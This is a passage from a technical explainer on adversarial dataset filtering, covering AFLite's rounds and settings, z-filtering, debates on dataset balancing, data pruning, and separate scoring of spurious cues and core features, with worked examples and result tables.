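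In the first round, pair 1 scores 8/8 = 1 and pairs 2 and 3 score 7/8 = 0.875, so the filter removes all three. Pair 4 scores 6/8 = 0.75, which meets the threshold, but it stays because the filter has already removed k pairs this round. Pairs 5 and 6 score 5/8 = 0.625 and would stay however large k was. Pairs 9 and 10 score very low because the classifiers have learned to treat "not" as a sign of contradiction, and these pairs contain "not" but aren't contradictions.

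The round has also deleted many similar pairs elsewhere in the dataset, so the next classifiers train on fewer contradictions containing "not" and rely on the word less. Pair 4 drops to 4/8 and stays in the dataset for now, while pairs 9 and 10 rise. Because the strongest cues are now less common, the classifiers give more weight to another cue, the added purpose in pair 5. That pair rises to 7/8, and the second round deletes it.

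A filter that ranked the ten pairs once and deleted the top four would have deleted pair 4 and kept pair 5. With rescoring, the filter keeps pair 4 and deletes pair 5. Using the old scores would also have overstated the progress. The average over all ten pairs is 48/80, or 0.60. The seven surviving pairs average 26/56, or 0.46, on the old scores, but 30/56, or 0.54, on the new ones.

### Settings and cost

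The two AFLite papers report the following settings. In QNLI, a model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. "Circles" is an artificial dataset that Le Bras and colleagues made to test the filter.

| Dataset | Splits per round (m) | Training examples per classifier (t) | Deletions per round (k) | Threshold (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 64 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 0.75 |
| MultiNLI | 64 | 40,000 | 10,000 | 0.75 |
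| QNLI | 64 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 0.75 |
| ImageNet | 64 | 32,700 | 33,600 | none |
| WINOGRANDE | 64 | 10,000 | 500 | 0.75 |
| Circles | 128 | 100 | 1 | 0.75 |

The run with the SNLI settings left 92,000 training pairs, which Le Bras and colleagues used as a harder benchmark. For the experiments on new data, they set the target size n directly to 182,000. They reasoned that a model needs enough examples of the task to do well on other data.

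The filter has to delete about 313,000 of SNLI's 495,000 pairs to reach 182,000. If m and k were the same in that run, this takes about 32 rounds at 10,000 pairs a round, and roughly 2,000 linear classifiers at 64 a round. By the same arithmetic, the WINOGRANDE run took about 70 rounds and 4,500 classifiers. Deleting SNLI pairs one at a time would take 313,000 rounds and 20 million classifiers, so a large k is hard to avoid on a dataset of this size.

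Fixed embeddings make it practical to train 2,000 classifiers. Without them, RoBERTa would have to be fine-tuned 2,000 times. One of the two methods Brown and colleagues use to score questions fine-tunes a language model with 7 billion parameters on five different parts of the benchmark. This takes about 36 minutes on a single high-end processor for the 5,130 questions of VSI-Bench, so twenty rounds would take about 12 hours. They filtered that benchmark with their other method, which trains in seconds on an ordinary processor but needs features designed by hand.

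A small m saves time but makes the scores noisier. In the first SNLI round, each split holds out about 90% of the pairs, so a pair gets about 58 predictions from the 64 classifiers. For a pair with a true score of 0.75, the standard error is about 0.06. It is slightly larger late in the run, because the 50,000 training pairs are a bigger share of what remains and each pair gets fewer predictions. Whether many pairs near the cut-off are deleted therefore depends on chance, and two runs with different random splits will not delete exactly the same ones.

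### A test with planted cues

With real data, nobody has a list of the examples that contain cues, so Le Bras and colleagues made a dataset and planted the cues themselves. Its points lie on a plane and form two classes, arranged in concentric circles. No straight line separates an inner circle from the ring around it, so logistic regression cannot tell the classes apart by position, but a support vector machine with curved boundaries can.

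They then gave every point some extra numbers. For 75% of the points in each class, these came from a distribution specific to that class, which made them a cue that a linear classifier could use. For the other 25% they were random noise. The team made four versions with different distances between the circles, filtered each one, and compared the accuracy of the two models before and after:

| Separation | Logistic regression, before | After | Curved boundary, before | After |
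|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 83.5% | 50.7% | 97.0% | 90.7% |
| 0.7 | 74.3% | 52.4% | 89.9% | 82.5% |
| 0.6 | 74.3% | 53.1% | 87.6% | 77.8% |
| 0.4 | 75.4% | 53.4% | 83.8% | 70.7% |

Logistic regression's accuracy fell almost to chance in all four versions, so the filter had made the cue nearly useless. The model with the curved boundary lost between 6 and 13 percentage points, and it lost most where the circles were closest together. Some loss was to be expected, because this model had also been using the cue and the filter left it with fewer data points to learn from. In the version with the widest separation, the team had also deliberately mislabelled some of the data points with cues. The filter removed most of these, though it was not designed to find labelling errors.

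The experiment shows that the loop works when its main assumption holds: a linear classifier can use the cue but not the core feature. The circles satisfy this assumption by construction, but it is doubtful for SNLI, where the embeddings come from the last layer of a warm-up model fine-tuned on the task. That model's output layer is itself a linear classifier on the same embeddings, so AFLite's classifiers can also use anything the model has learned about how the two sentences relate. A pair can therefore get a high score because the model has learned to recognize how its sentences relate.

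Sakaguchi and colleagues checked the effect on real puzzles by reducing the embeddings to one dimension and measuring how far apart the two possible answers lay. They used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. It was 2.53 before filtering and 2.51 after random deletion. Deleting puzzles based on links between single words and answers lowered it only to 2.42, while AFLite lowered it to 0.12. The filter had used these same embeddings, so the drop confirms that the loop works as intended. Testing whether other cues survived would require different embeddings.

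### Ranking once or rescoring every round

A single round of filtering would take much less compute than the full loop. Le Bras and colleagues tried this on SNLI by training one model, ranking the pairs once and deleting the most predictable ones until 92,000 were left. RoBERTa scored 72.1% on the resulting dataset, 62.6% on a set of the same size from the full loop, and 88.3% on a random subset of that size. Lower scores mean harder datasets, so the full loop removed more of the pairs that RoBERTa could easily solve, but the single round still achieved well over half of the reduction in score.

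The single pass used one model in one round, while the full loop used 64 classifiers in each of many rounds, so some of the 9.5-point difference may come from averaging over many classifiers rather than from rescoring. A harder set may also contain a larger share of ambiguous or mislabelled pairs. The comparison does not test accuracy on new data.

Namjoo and colleagues isolated the effect of rescoring in their work on TruthfulQA. Their filter uses their six surface features. It scores a question pair highly when its true and false answers differ in the same direction as true and false answers do across the dataset, with more weight on the features that the classifier relies on most. It deletes the highest-scoring pair, refits the classifier and rescores the remaining pairs. For comparison, they computed the same scores once at the start and deleted pairs in that fixed order.

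They measured the remaining cues by the probability that the classifier rates a random true answer above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing. This started at 0.715, and both methods reached 0.60 with about 600 of the 790 pairs left. Deleting pairs in a fixed order never brought it below 0.583, however many were removed, while rescoring brought it to 0.51 with 401 pairs left. So a single ranking is enough to remove the most obvious cues, but the rest can be detected only after those are gone.

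Because deletion is greedy, Namjoo and colleagues added a step that AFLite lacks. Once the filter reaches its target, it rechecks the deleted pairs and restores any that do not push the classifier above the target again. This step restored 89 of the 476 pairs in their released version.

Rescoring also partly answers the objection by Gururangan and colleagues that deletion can turn a cue for one label into a cue for the others. A single pass would not correct this, but in a loop the next classifiers train on the changed data and learn the reversed cue. The examples that contain it then get higher scores, and the filter starts to delete them too. This is one reason Brown and colleagues rescore after every batch. The correction is incomplete because the loop stops at its target size or threshold even if reversed cues remain.

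The importance of the later rounds depends on k, which limits how many examples the filter can delete before it rescores. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, ran AFLite on four language datasets to make harder test sets. They filtered the training examples in the usual way and used the same classifiers to score separate validation examples, on which no classifier ever trained. They set no limit on how many validation examples each round could remove. In most cases the first round removed more than half of them, and all the later rounds together removed far fewer. The first round also tended to remove more when a stronger pretrained model supplied the embeddings.

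## Choosing the adversary and how much to remove

AFLite's users have to choose which embeddings it runs on and how large the filtered dataset will be. The network that supplies the embeddings is in effect the adversary, because the linear classifiers can predict a label only from what that network has encoded. The final size determines how far the filter goes down the ranking of predictable examples.

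### Three adversaries on SNLI

Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI with three different adversaries. The weakest was ESIM, a 2016 network that compares two sentences, combined with GloVe, a table that gives each word the same numbers wherever it occurs. The other two were BERT and RoBERTa. The researchers then trained and tested models on what each filter had left. The table gives accuracy in percent:

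| | Full SNLI | Filtered with GloVe and ESIM | Filtered with BERT | Filtered with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 78.9 | 71.4 | 62.6 |
| BERT | 91.3 | 74.7 | 61.8 | 57.0 |
| RoBERTa, second sentence only | 72.0 | 53.6 | 49.5 | 48.5 |
| Word-label associations only | 54.5 | 41.1 | 41.5 | 41.9 |
| People | 88.1 | 82.3 | 80.3 | 77.8 |
| Training pairs left | 550,000 | 138,000 | 109,000 | 92,000 |

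A stronger adversary leaves fewer pairs, and models that see both sentences score lower on them. The smaller training sets explain little of the drop, since RoBERTa loses only 4.3 points when trained on a random 92,000 pairs. The drop also occurs when the adversary and the tested model are different networks. BERT does worse on data filtered with RoBERTa than on data filtered with BERT.

In the lower rows, switching the adversary from GloVe and ESIM to BERT lowers RoBERTa's accuracy by 7.5 points on full pairs and by 4.1 on second sentences alone. Switching from BERT to RoBERTa lowers it by another 8.8 points on full pairs but only 1.0 on second sentences, and the word-association score does not fall. So the strongest adversary removes few additional cues that a hypothesis-only model can detect. The extra pairs it deletes may contain cues that span both sentences, such as word overlap, but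 they may also be easy because RoBERTa has learned how the two sentences relate. Human accuracy falls by 2.5 points at the same step, which suggests that some of the deleted pairs were just clear examples. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that their filter may remove genuinely easy examples.

This is the dilemma in choosing an adversary. A weak one misses subtle cues, and the final model can still learn them. A strong one finds more cues but also predicts many examples from their core features. The ideal adversary would know every cue and nothing about the task. (For benchmarks the choice has a further effect: Phang and colleagues tried 18 adversaries and found that the ranking of the tested models depended on which one did the filtering.)

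One way to limit an adversary is to stop its training early, because networks tend to learn simple features first. Kishida and Nakayama (2019), in *Empirical Study of Easy and Hard Examples in CNN Training*, rated how easy each image was by its error early in training, averaged over ten runs. The easy images at that stage were largely the same across different image networks. But the easiest tenth early in training shared only 13% to 24% of its images with the easiest tenth at the end, compared with 10% expected by chance. An adversary that stops early would therefore flag mostly different images from one that trains to the end, even with the same architecture.

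Another way is to hide part of the input. A hypothesis-only adversary is not given the premise, so it cannot score a pair highly for its core feature, which is how the two sentences relate, but it also misses word overlap between them. The remaining option is to decide in advance which features count as shallow and give the adversary only those.

### Counting features instead of training an adversary

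Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) supply the theory for this approach in *Competency Problems*. They assume that in a language-understanding task, no simple feature should carry information about the label by itself. If there are three labels, P(label | x) should be 1/3 for each label, where x is any such feature. They call a task that meets this condition a competency problem. Film reviews containing "amazing" are mostly positive, but a competent reader knows the word can be negated or sarcastic and does not judge a review by it alone.

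The assumption is stricter than this literature's usual idea of a shallow cue. One of their datasets contains an exception, involving phrases that can belong to a verb ("We ate spaghetti with forks") or to a noun ("We ate spaghetti with meatballs"). When the verb is "have" and the phrase starts with "of", the phrase almost never belongs to the verb. This is a rule of English, so it would hold in any dataset.

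They also model how bias enters a dataset. Suppose a word is equally common with labels A and B, and writers discard a fraction r of the examples in which it occurs with B. For every example with A, 1 − r examples with B remain, so the share with A is

1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

The share is one half at r = 0, two thirds at r = 0.5, and close to 1 when writers discard nearly everything. Collecting more data in the same way does not change it, but it does make the bias easier to detect. Their test for a word and a label is

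z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that have the label, and p₀ is the share expected without bias, which is 1/3 for NLI.

In the invented table of 3,000 sentences used above for PMI, "never" occurs 200 times, 160 of them in contradictions, so its z is (0.8 − 0.333)/0.0333 = 14. A word that occurs only twice, both times in contradictions, has a z of only 2, so the test handles rare words without the smoothing that PMI needed. A word that occurs 20,000 times, 36% of them in contradictions, has a z of 8, even though its PMI is close to zero.

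Gardner and colleagues correct for testing 28,000 words at once, which puts the cut-off at a z of about 5. By this standard, SNLI has far more biased words than one would expect from the PMI lists, including very ordinary ones. "For" and "to" have the highest z for the neutral label, and "there" has the highest for entailment.

A high z shows that a bias exists, but a model may not use it. To test this, the researchers gave trained models one-word inputs. A model trained on SNLI assigned a label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability for the 50 words with the highest z for that label than for the 50 with the lowest. The difference was 2 points for RTE, which has about a hundredth as much data. Real inputs are longer than one word, so these differences are only a rough guide to how models treat real sentences.

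### z-filtering

Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, turned this test into a filter. Their features are:

- every word and every pair of neighbouring words, counted separately for the two sentences;
- the length of the second sentence, and its length relative to the first;
- the share of the second sentence's words that also occur in the first;
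- the label that a hypothesis-only BERT predicts;
- a dummy feature that every example has.

The dummy feature keeps the labels balanced. If contradictions become too common, the feature gets a high z for contradiction, and the filter starts rejecting them.

AFLite starts with the full dataset and deletes. z-filtering starts with an empty set and adds:

1. Compute z for every feature and label in the set accepted so far.
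2. For each label, list the 20 features with the highest z.
3. Take the next batch of examples and reject any that has a feature on the list for its own label. Accept the others.
4. Repeat until no batches remain.

While "nobody" is on the contradiction list, for example, the filter rejects further contradictions that contain it but still accepts entailments that do. If there are enough of these entailments, the word becomes less informative and can drop off the list. The outcome depends on the order of the batches because the filter considers each example only once.

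z-filtering penalises a pair that a network can label by valid inference only if the pair also has a listed feature. In the pair about the man in the green apron, for example, every word of "A man smiles" also occurs in the first sentence. Complete overlap is one of the five features with the highest z for entailment in SNLI, so z-filtering would reject this valid and harmless pair too while overlap stayed on the list.

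Wu and colleagues' method still relies partly on a trained adversary, because one of its features is the prediction of a hypothesis-only BERT. In SNLI, that feature has a z-statistic of 422 to 436, depending on the label, while the next highest feature reaches 123. Wu and colleagues trained the BERT on the same dataset whose pairs it then labelled, so memorisation may have raised these values. AFLite avoids this problem by using only held-out predictions.

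Most of the reported gains come from a larger procedure, in which GPT-2, a text generator, writes new sentence pairs and the filter screens them. The filter removed about 85% of the pairs from a generator trained on ordinary SNLI, so the generator had evidently learned the cues. The team then retrained it to avoid them. The table shows the accuracy of BERT-base after training on different mixtures. "Hard" is the part of SNLI's test set that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong:

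| Training data | Pairs | SNLI test | Hard part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SNLI | 549,000 | 90.5 | 80.3 |
| Filtered SNLI | 127,000 | 84.9 | 80.5 |
| Filtered generated pairs | 549,000 | 88.1 | 80.7 |
| Filtered SNLI and filtered generated pairs | 549,000 | 87.6 | 82.4 |
| Filtered SNLI and filtered generated pairs | 928,000 | 88.1 | 82.8 |
| Original SNLI and unfiltered generated pairs | 1,142,000 | 90.7 | 81.5 |
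| Original SNLI and filtered generated pairs | 1,142,000 | 90.7 | 81.8 |

Filtering alone lowered accuracy by 5.6 points on the ordinary test and raised it by 0.2 on the hard part, a gain well within the variation between training runs. But the filtered set had less than a quarter of the data, and a random subset of that size would probably have lost accuracy on both. Wu and colleagues did not include such a subset, so we can't tell from the table how much the filter itself helps. Adding generated pairs to the filtered data raised the hard score by about 2 points when the total matched the original dataset's size. When the team kept all of SNLI, filtering the generated pairs made a difference of only 0.3 points.

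The hard subset still comes from SNLI's own test set. HANS is an independent test designed to catch models that rely on word overlap and similar patterns. On HANS, BERT-base scored 54.4% when trained on MultiNLI and 67.7% when trained on the filtered and extended version. This improvement is large, but it again combines the effects of filtering and new text. Stronger models gained less from the treatment. On SNLI's hard subset, BERT-base gained 2.5 points, RoBERTa-base 1.7 and RoBERTa-large 1.5.

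### Too little filtering and too much

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, doubt that any filter can get the amount right. They begin with the definition of a spurious correlation, which varies between papers:

| Their name | A correlation is spurious if | "Cat" and contradiction | "Amazing" and a positive review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingenuine | nothing about the world explains it | Spurious | Genuine |
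| Ungeneralizable | it works on some examples but not in general | Spurious | Depends on how often it fails |
| Every-word | it links any single word to a label | Spurious | Spurious |

The every-word definition is the competency assumption. AFLite follows none of the three definitions, because it removes examples whose labels a linear classifier can predict from the embeddings, whether the classifier relies on legitimate or spurious features.

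They argue that balancing single words is not enough, using the example of a training set of four reviews in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still get every review right by memorising the two-word phrases. It would then call "not very good" positive, because the phrase contains "very good", and would have to guess at "good" alone. Removing every cue therefore also requires balancing word pairs and, by the same reasoning, longer combinations.

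To show where this leads, they use the XOR function, whose output is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1:

| Input | Original label | Label of the added copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the original data, neither input alone predicts the label, but the two together determine it. Balancing the pairs requires adding a copy of each row with the opposite label, which makes the function impossible to learn. Likewise, if the longest document in a text dataset has n words, balancing every combination of up to n words removes all information about the labels.

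Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that filtering with ever stronger adversaries moves towards this state. Models soon solve each filtered dataset, and researchers then filter the next one more aggressively. On *HellaSwag*, for example, accuracy rose from 47% to 93%, and on *WINOGRANDE* from 79% to 90%. They leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing removes all the cues and keeps enough signal.

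They also think removing every such correlation would be undesirable. People fill in missing context with likely assumptions, such as that someone who receives a gift is happy. A model trained on data without these regularities would have no default assumptions to use when a text leaves something out. They make an exception for social stereotypes, which they don't want models to learn. For other correlations, they would rather add training texts with negation, sarcasm and metaphor, let models decline to answer, and rely less on large training sets.

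### Whether the argument applies to a filter that stops early

Schwartz and Stanovsky concede that balancing can remove some cues, improve generalisation and make training more efficient, but argue that it can't remove every cue. AFLite is not designed to do so, since it stops at a threshold or a target size.

Half of the argument still applies, because a filter that stops early leaves cues behind. SNLI filtered with RoBERTa probably still contains some. RoBERTa scores 48.5% on it when given only the second sentence of each pair, though part of that score may come from guessing the most common label, since the filter keeps many more neutral pairs than contradictions.

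The other half, that too much balancing leaves nothing to learn, is true only at an extreme that no usable filter reaches. Because a filter only deletes examples, it cannot add the opposite-label copies in the XOR table. If every full input occurs with only one label, as nearly all sentence pairs do, balancing full inputs by deletion means deleting everything. On the 92,000 pairs left by the most aggressive SNLI filter, people still agree with the labels 77.8% of the time and RoBERTa reaches 62.6% accuracy, so there is still plenty to learn.

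XOR also shows how the amount removed depends on the adversary. Suppose a dataset contains thousands of copies of the four original rows, and AFLite uses the two inputs directly as embeddings. No linear classifier can compute XOR, so the predictability scores stay near one half, below the 0.75 threshold, and the filter deletes nothing. If the embeddings instead come from the last layer of a network that has already learned XOR, the linear classifiers get every example right, all the scores equal 1, and the filter deletes examples until it reaches its target size. The data contain no shallow cue in either case. The threshold therefore doesn't protect the core feature when the adversary is strong, and only the target size limits how much is deleted.

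Gardner and colleagues provide some evidence about partial filtering on real data. They took the SNLI pairs that *Dataset Cartography*, a 2020 method, classes as ambiguous because a model's confidence in the right label fluctuates during training. They then balanced the labels, which left about 24% of the dataset. In this subset, far fewer words deviated from the competency assumption than in a random sample of the same size. The improvement covered both common words with a slight bias and rare words with a strong one. Earlier work had found that models trained on the ambiguous pairs generalise better than those trained on all of SNLI. Partial filtering can therefore reduce many small biases at once without removing the signal, although the method used here is not AFLite and ranks the pairs only once.

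Their reservation concerns words with extreme bias. Nearly every SNLI sentence with "nobody" is a contradiction, so a filter that removes those sentences may in effect remove the word from the training data. The final model would then have to rely on what it learned about "nobody" before fine-tuning. It would also have to rely on earlier training for the common sense that Schwartz and Stanovsky worry will be missing. A network pretrained on large amounts of text has probably learned that people like gifts, but an image network trained from scratch on the filtered data has no earlier training to rely on.

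### What data pruning shows about the amount

Research on data pruning studies how many training examples a model can do without. Most of it aims to save computing time, not to remove cues, but it uses similar rankings from easy to hard. Freese and Theunissen (2026), in *Data Pruning*, tested two popular scores, removing anywhere from none to nearly all of the examples. The first score counts how often a network forgets an example, meaning that it gets the example wrong after getting it right. The second measures the size of the network's error after 20 passes through the data. Both methods treat high-scoring examples as important and remove the easy, low-scoring ones first.

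The experiments used three datasets: an artificial one, the handwritten digits of MNIST, and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Removing about 40% of the artificial data, 90% of MNIST, or 40% of CIFAR-10 barely reduced accuracy. At those levels, using the scores to choose which examples to remove gave accuracy about 2 points higher than random removal on CIFAR-10, with smaller gains on the other two. When very few examples remained, random removal worked better than either score, and so did reversing the rankings to keep the easy examples instead of the hardest.

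Freese and Theunissen suggest that an easy example is redundant only while others like it remain, so the last few become important once the filter has removed most of them. This partly matches earlier theoretical work by Sorscher and colleagues, who advise removing easy examples when data are plentiful and hard ones when data are scarce. But a random mixture did best when the training set was very small, which suggests that such a set needs both easy and hard examples.

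Kishida and Nakayama had similarly found that accuracy fell sharply when they removed too many easy images at once. It held up better when they removed 10% of the images at a time and recomputed the scores after each step. On ImageNet, with 30% removed, this stepwise method beat random removal by about 1.1 points. Their explanation is that if most of the dogs in the training images are white, most of those in the test images are too, so a model that has seen few white dogs does badly. This assumes an in-distribution test. The loss could be smaller on independent images, where white dogs need not be the majority. Freese and Theunissen also used only in-distribution tests, so neither study can show how much filtering is best for new kinds of data, though both give an idea of how much accuracy can be lost. The loss can be more abrupt with language data, since training sometimes fails outright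 when no easy examples are left.

Wrong labels make the problem worse. When Freese and Theunissen replaced 30% of the labels with random wrong ones, both scores ranked the mislabelled examples as hard, so these were kept to the end and accuracy collapsed. Removing the hardest examples first discarded the mislabelled ones early and raised accuracy at the start. *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty* (2025) reports that methods cope better with noise when they remove both the hardest and the easiest examples. Nearly all of the first 10% of examples removed using the paper's own score were mislabelled.

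AFLite has the same weakness, because a mislabelled example usually has a low predictability score, so the filter keeps it. If a fraction e of the labels is wrong and the filter keeps a fraction s of the data, including every mislabelled example, the fraction of wrong labels rises to e/s. If 2% of SNLI's labels were wrong, cutting its 495,000 pairs to 182,000 would raise that to 5.4%, and cutting them to 92,000 would raise it to 10.8%. These are upper limits, because a cue sometimes agrees with the wrong label and the filter then removes the example, as it did in the circles experiment.

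### Scoring the cue and the core feature separately

Keeping hard examples also has mixed effects on datasets with known cues. Fazla and Hashemi kept 10% of four image datasets and measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of class and cue where the model does worst. In Waterbirds, one such group is waterbirds in front of land. In the coloured digits, colour matches the class in 99.5% of examples.

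| Training data | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | MetaShift | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 81.2 | 56.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| Random 10% | 62.2 | 1.8 | 66.0 | 51.1 |
| Hardest 10% | 88.1 | 52.7 | 35.2 | 28.5 |
| Easiest 10% | 39.9 | 0.0 | 53.5 | 35.6 |
| 10% chosen with separate scores | 91.9 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 84.3 |

Keeping the hardest examples works much better than random selection on the first two datasets and much worse on the other two. A single difficulty score carries little information about the core feature, so hard examples can be free of the cue and still be poor training data for the task.

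Fazla and Hashemi train two networks to give each example two scores. The first network gives more and more weight to examples that are already easy for it, so it mainly learns the cue. The second trains with the first network's predictions added to its own, so it learns what the first did not. An example's average error in the first network measures how hard its cue is, and its average error in the second measures how hard its core feature is.

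The method first keeps the examples in which the cue does not help, up to the planned size. If there is room left, it adds examples in which the cue does help, choosing those with the easiest core features when the final set is large and sampling across all levels of difficulty when it is small. It prefers easy core features because *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning* (Mulchandani and Kim, 2025) traced a model's reliance on a cue mainly to the small number of examples that combine an easy cue with a hard core feature.

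AFLite deletes an example early if it has both an easy cue and an easy core feature, whereas Fazla and Hashemi keep it if they have room. Their results support keeping it, but all four of their datasets consist of images with a single dominant cue. SNLI has thousands of weak cues, and it is unclear whether a first network could isolate them.

### Setting the threshold and the final size

Le Bras and colleagues point out that the threshold determines which examples stay and therefore how many, so in practice a user sets either the threshold or the final dataset size, and the other follows. For training, setting the size is safer because a strong adversary can push nearly every example above any threshold.

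Training the final model on random subsets first is a sensible way to choose how much data to keep, because filtering has to make up for the accuracy lost by using less data before it can help on new data. If accuracy already drops a lot with a random half of the dataset, the dataset is too small to filter heavily. The same subsets later serve as size-matched controls. The share of examples kept should also be several times the estimated share of wrong labels. If it can't be, the labels have to be cleaned first.

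The right threshold depends on chance accuracy and on the number of predictions behind each score. With two labels and eight predictions per example, a classifier that guesses at random reaches 0.75 on about 14% of examples. With 58 predictions, it reaches 0.75 on fewer than one in 5,000. The usual threshold of 0.75 is therefore reasonable with 64 splits, but with only eight predictions per example it would delete many examples by luck.

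The adversary should be no stronger than it needs to be to detect the cues. If a hypothesis-only model or word overlap accounts for most of the problem, an adversary limited to those features avoids deleting pairs for their core features. With a stronger adversary, it helps to remove examples in small steps and repeat the partial-input test after each. Once the partial-input score stops falling, as it nearly did between the BERT and RoBERTa filters on SNLI, further deletions probably remove more of the task than of the cues a partial-input test can detect. A drop in human accuracy is another warning sign, and it can be checked on SNLI without new annotation because the development pairs already have five labels each.

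Label proportions also need checking. Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025), in *DROP*, found that existing pruning methods can produce highly biased classifiers. AFLite shifted SNLI towards neutral pairs. A separate quota for each label prevents that shift but does not protect individual words, so the words with the highest z before filtering should be counted afterwards to confirm that each still occurs, and with more than one label.

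## Checking which examples were discarded

A filter can run as intended and still discard good training data, because its score measures how predictable an example is but not why. To judge the result, researchers need to know whether a shallow cue points to each example's label and whether the example's core feature is easy or hard to learn.

### Four kinds of example

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples, with these invented counts:

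| | Core feature easy | Core feature hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue points to the label | 600 | 150 | 750 |
| No helpful cue | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The NLI pairs quoted earlier include all four kinds. "The man is not playing music", said of a man playing a guitar, has both a cue and an easy core feature. The pair about the woman selling bamboo sticks has the cue "not", but the reader also has to know that sellers take money. The pairs about the red balloon described as blue and the food fight have no obvious cue, but the first is easy and the second is hard.

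An adversary that can detect only the cue deletes 750 examples, including 150 of the 200 hard ones. Hard examples still make up a fifth of what remains, the same share as in a random subset of 250. But only 50 of them are left, which matters if the final model needs many hard examples.

A stronger adversary can also predict labels from easy core features, so the filter deletes the 200 easy examples without a cue as well, leaving only the 50 hard ones. Suppose that 20 of the other 950 examples have the wrong label and that the filter keeps them all, as it tends to do with such errors. Those 20 then make up 29% of the remaining 70 examples, compared with 2% of the original dataset. Someone who read 50 random examples would expect to find about 14 wrong labels after filtering, compared with one before.

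### Why one score cannot separate the four kinds

In real data, nobody knows which cell each example belongs to. One could estimate this by training a network briefly and seeing which examples it gets wrong, but the theorem by Fazla and Hashemi implies that these early errors largely follow the cue.

Their proof tracks each example's margin, which is the network's output multiplied by the right label (+1 or −1). The margin is positive when the network is right, and on average it starts at zero. With the symbols used earlier (β^c for the strength of the core feature, β^s for that of the cue and α for the share of examples in which the cue points to the right label), it initially changes at the rate

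β^c/2 + β^s(2α − 1)/2 if the cue agrees with the label, and

β^c/2 − β^s(2α − 1)/2 if it conflicts with the label.

The factor 2α − 1 is the share of examples whose cue agrees with the label minus the share whose cue conflicts with it. With β^c = 1, β^s = 2 and α = 0.95, the two rates are 1.4 and −0.4. The network therefore gets worse at first on examples with a conflicting cue, even though it is also learning the core feature. The error on these examples rises above log 2 (about 0.69), the error of a coin flip, while the error on the other examples falls below it.

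This version of the theorem gives every example the same core strength, so it cannot show how early errors vary with the difficulty of the core feature. An extended version gives each example its own strengths. The rate for example k is then proportional to

β_k^c S_c ± β_k^s S_s,

where S_c is the total core strength in the dataset, and S_s is the total cue strength of the agreeing examples minus that of the conflicting ones. A strong core feature can now outweigh a conflicting cue, so early errors do carry some information about the core feature. But a single number cannot separate the two contributions. An image of an ordinary bird on an unusual background can get the same score as an image of an unusual bird on an ordinary one.

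A further extension covers several cues, which is closer to SNLI. An example's error rises at first if its conflicting cues together are stronger than its core feature and agreeing cues combined. These results describe the start of training in an idealised network. The theorem does not directly cover AFLite's score, which comes from held-out predictions by linear classifiers. However, the score is also a single number that combines cue and core feature.

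### Giving each example two scores

Fazla and Hashemi's remedy, the pair of networks described earlier, scores the cue and the core feature separately. After each pass through the data, the cue network gives example i the weight

w_i = exp(−loss_i / median loss).

An example with the median error gets a weight of 0.37, one with half the median error gets 0.61, and one with three times the median error gets 0.05. This network trains for a tenth as long as the core network, to limit how much of the core feature it learns.

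The core network adds the logarithm of the cue network's probabilities to its own outputs. If the cue network is confident in the right label, the combined error is small and the core network learns little from that example. A high average error in the cue network (the cue score) means the cue does not help, and a high average error in the core network (the core score) means the core feature is hard. The two scores together place the example in one of the four cells.

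The researchers checked the scores on Waterbirds, where they could separate each bird from its background. The cue scores had a cosine similarity of 0.82 with scores from a network trained on backgrounds alone, and 0.57 with scores from one trained on birds alone. A value of 1 means the two sets of scores are proportional. Because errors are never negative, even unrelated scores have a similarity well above zero, so the 0.57 may not indicate much of a relationship. For the 100 images with the hardest birds, the core scores had a similarity of 0.92 with the birds-only scores.

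Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, and the background conflicts with the bird in only 240 of them. Keeping 10% of the data leaves about 480 images, enough to include all 240 and as many others. This raised worst-group accuracy but lowered average accuracy from 98.0% to 92.8%. Keeping 20% was a better compromise, with worst-group accuracy of 90.6%, only 1.3 points lower than with 10%, and average accuracy of 96.7%.

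Most of the gain on Waterbirds comes from finding the images without a helpful cue, as another experiment by Fazla and Hashemi indicates. They used the true group labels to keep those images and then filled the remaining places either at random or with the help of the core score. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with 20% of MetaShift and 10% of the other datasets kept:

| Remaining places filled | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | MetaShift | UrbanCars |
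|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 92.7 | 71.7 | 80.8 | 84.0 |
| Using the core score | 92.1 | 88.3 | 85.4 | 85.2 |

The core score made a large difference only on the coloured digits. Even there, the random version's results varied a lot across its three runs, with a standard deviation of 14 points.

### When losing hard examples helps

Mulchandani and Kim give a reason to discard the 150 hard examples with a cue, although so far their removal has counted as a loss. They ranked the images of CIFAR-10 by a network's error early in training, before adding any cue, so the ranking mainly reflected the core feature. They then drew a vertical line through 100 images of one class (2% of that class) and trained a new network. To check whether it had learned the line as a cue, they drew the same line through test images of another class.

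The network assigned nearly all the marked test images to the wrong class when the 100 marked training images were the hardest in their class, and almost none when the training images were the easiest. With the easiest images, it relied on the line early in training but later stopped. Training favours any feature that reduces the error, and an example with an easy core feature soon has little error left for a cue to reduce.

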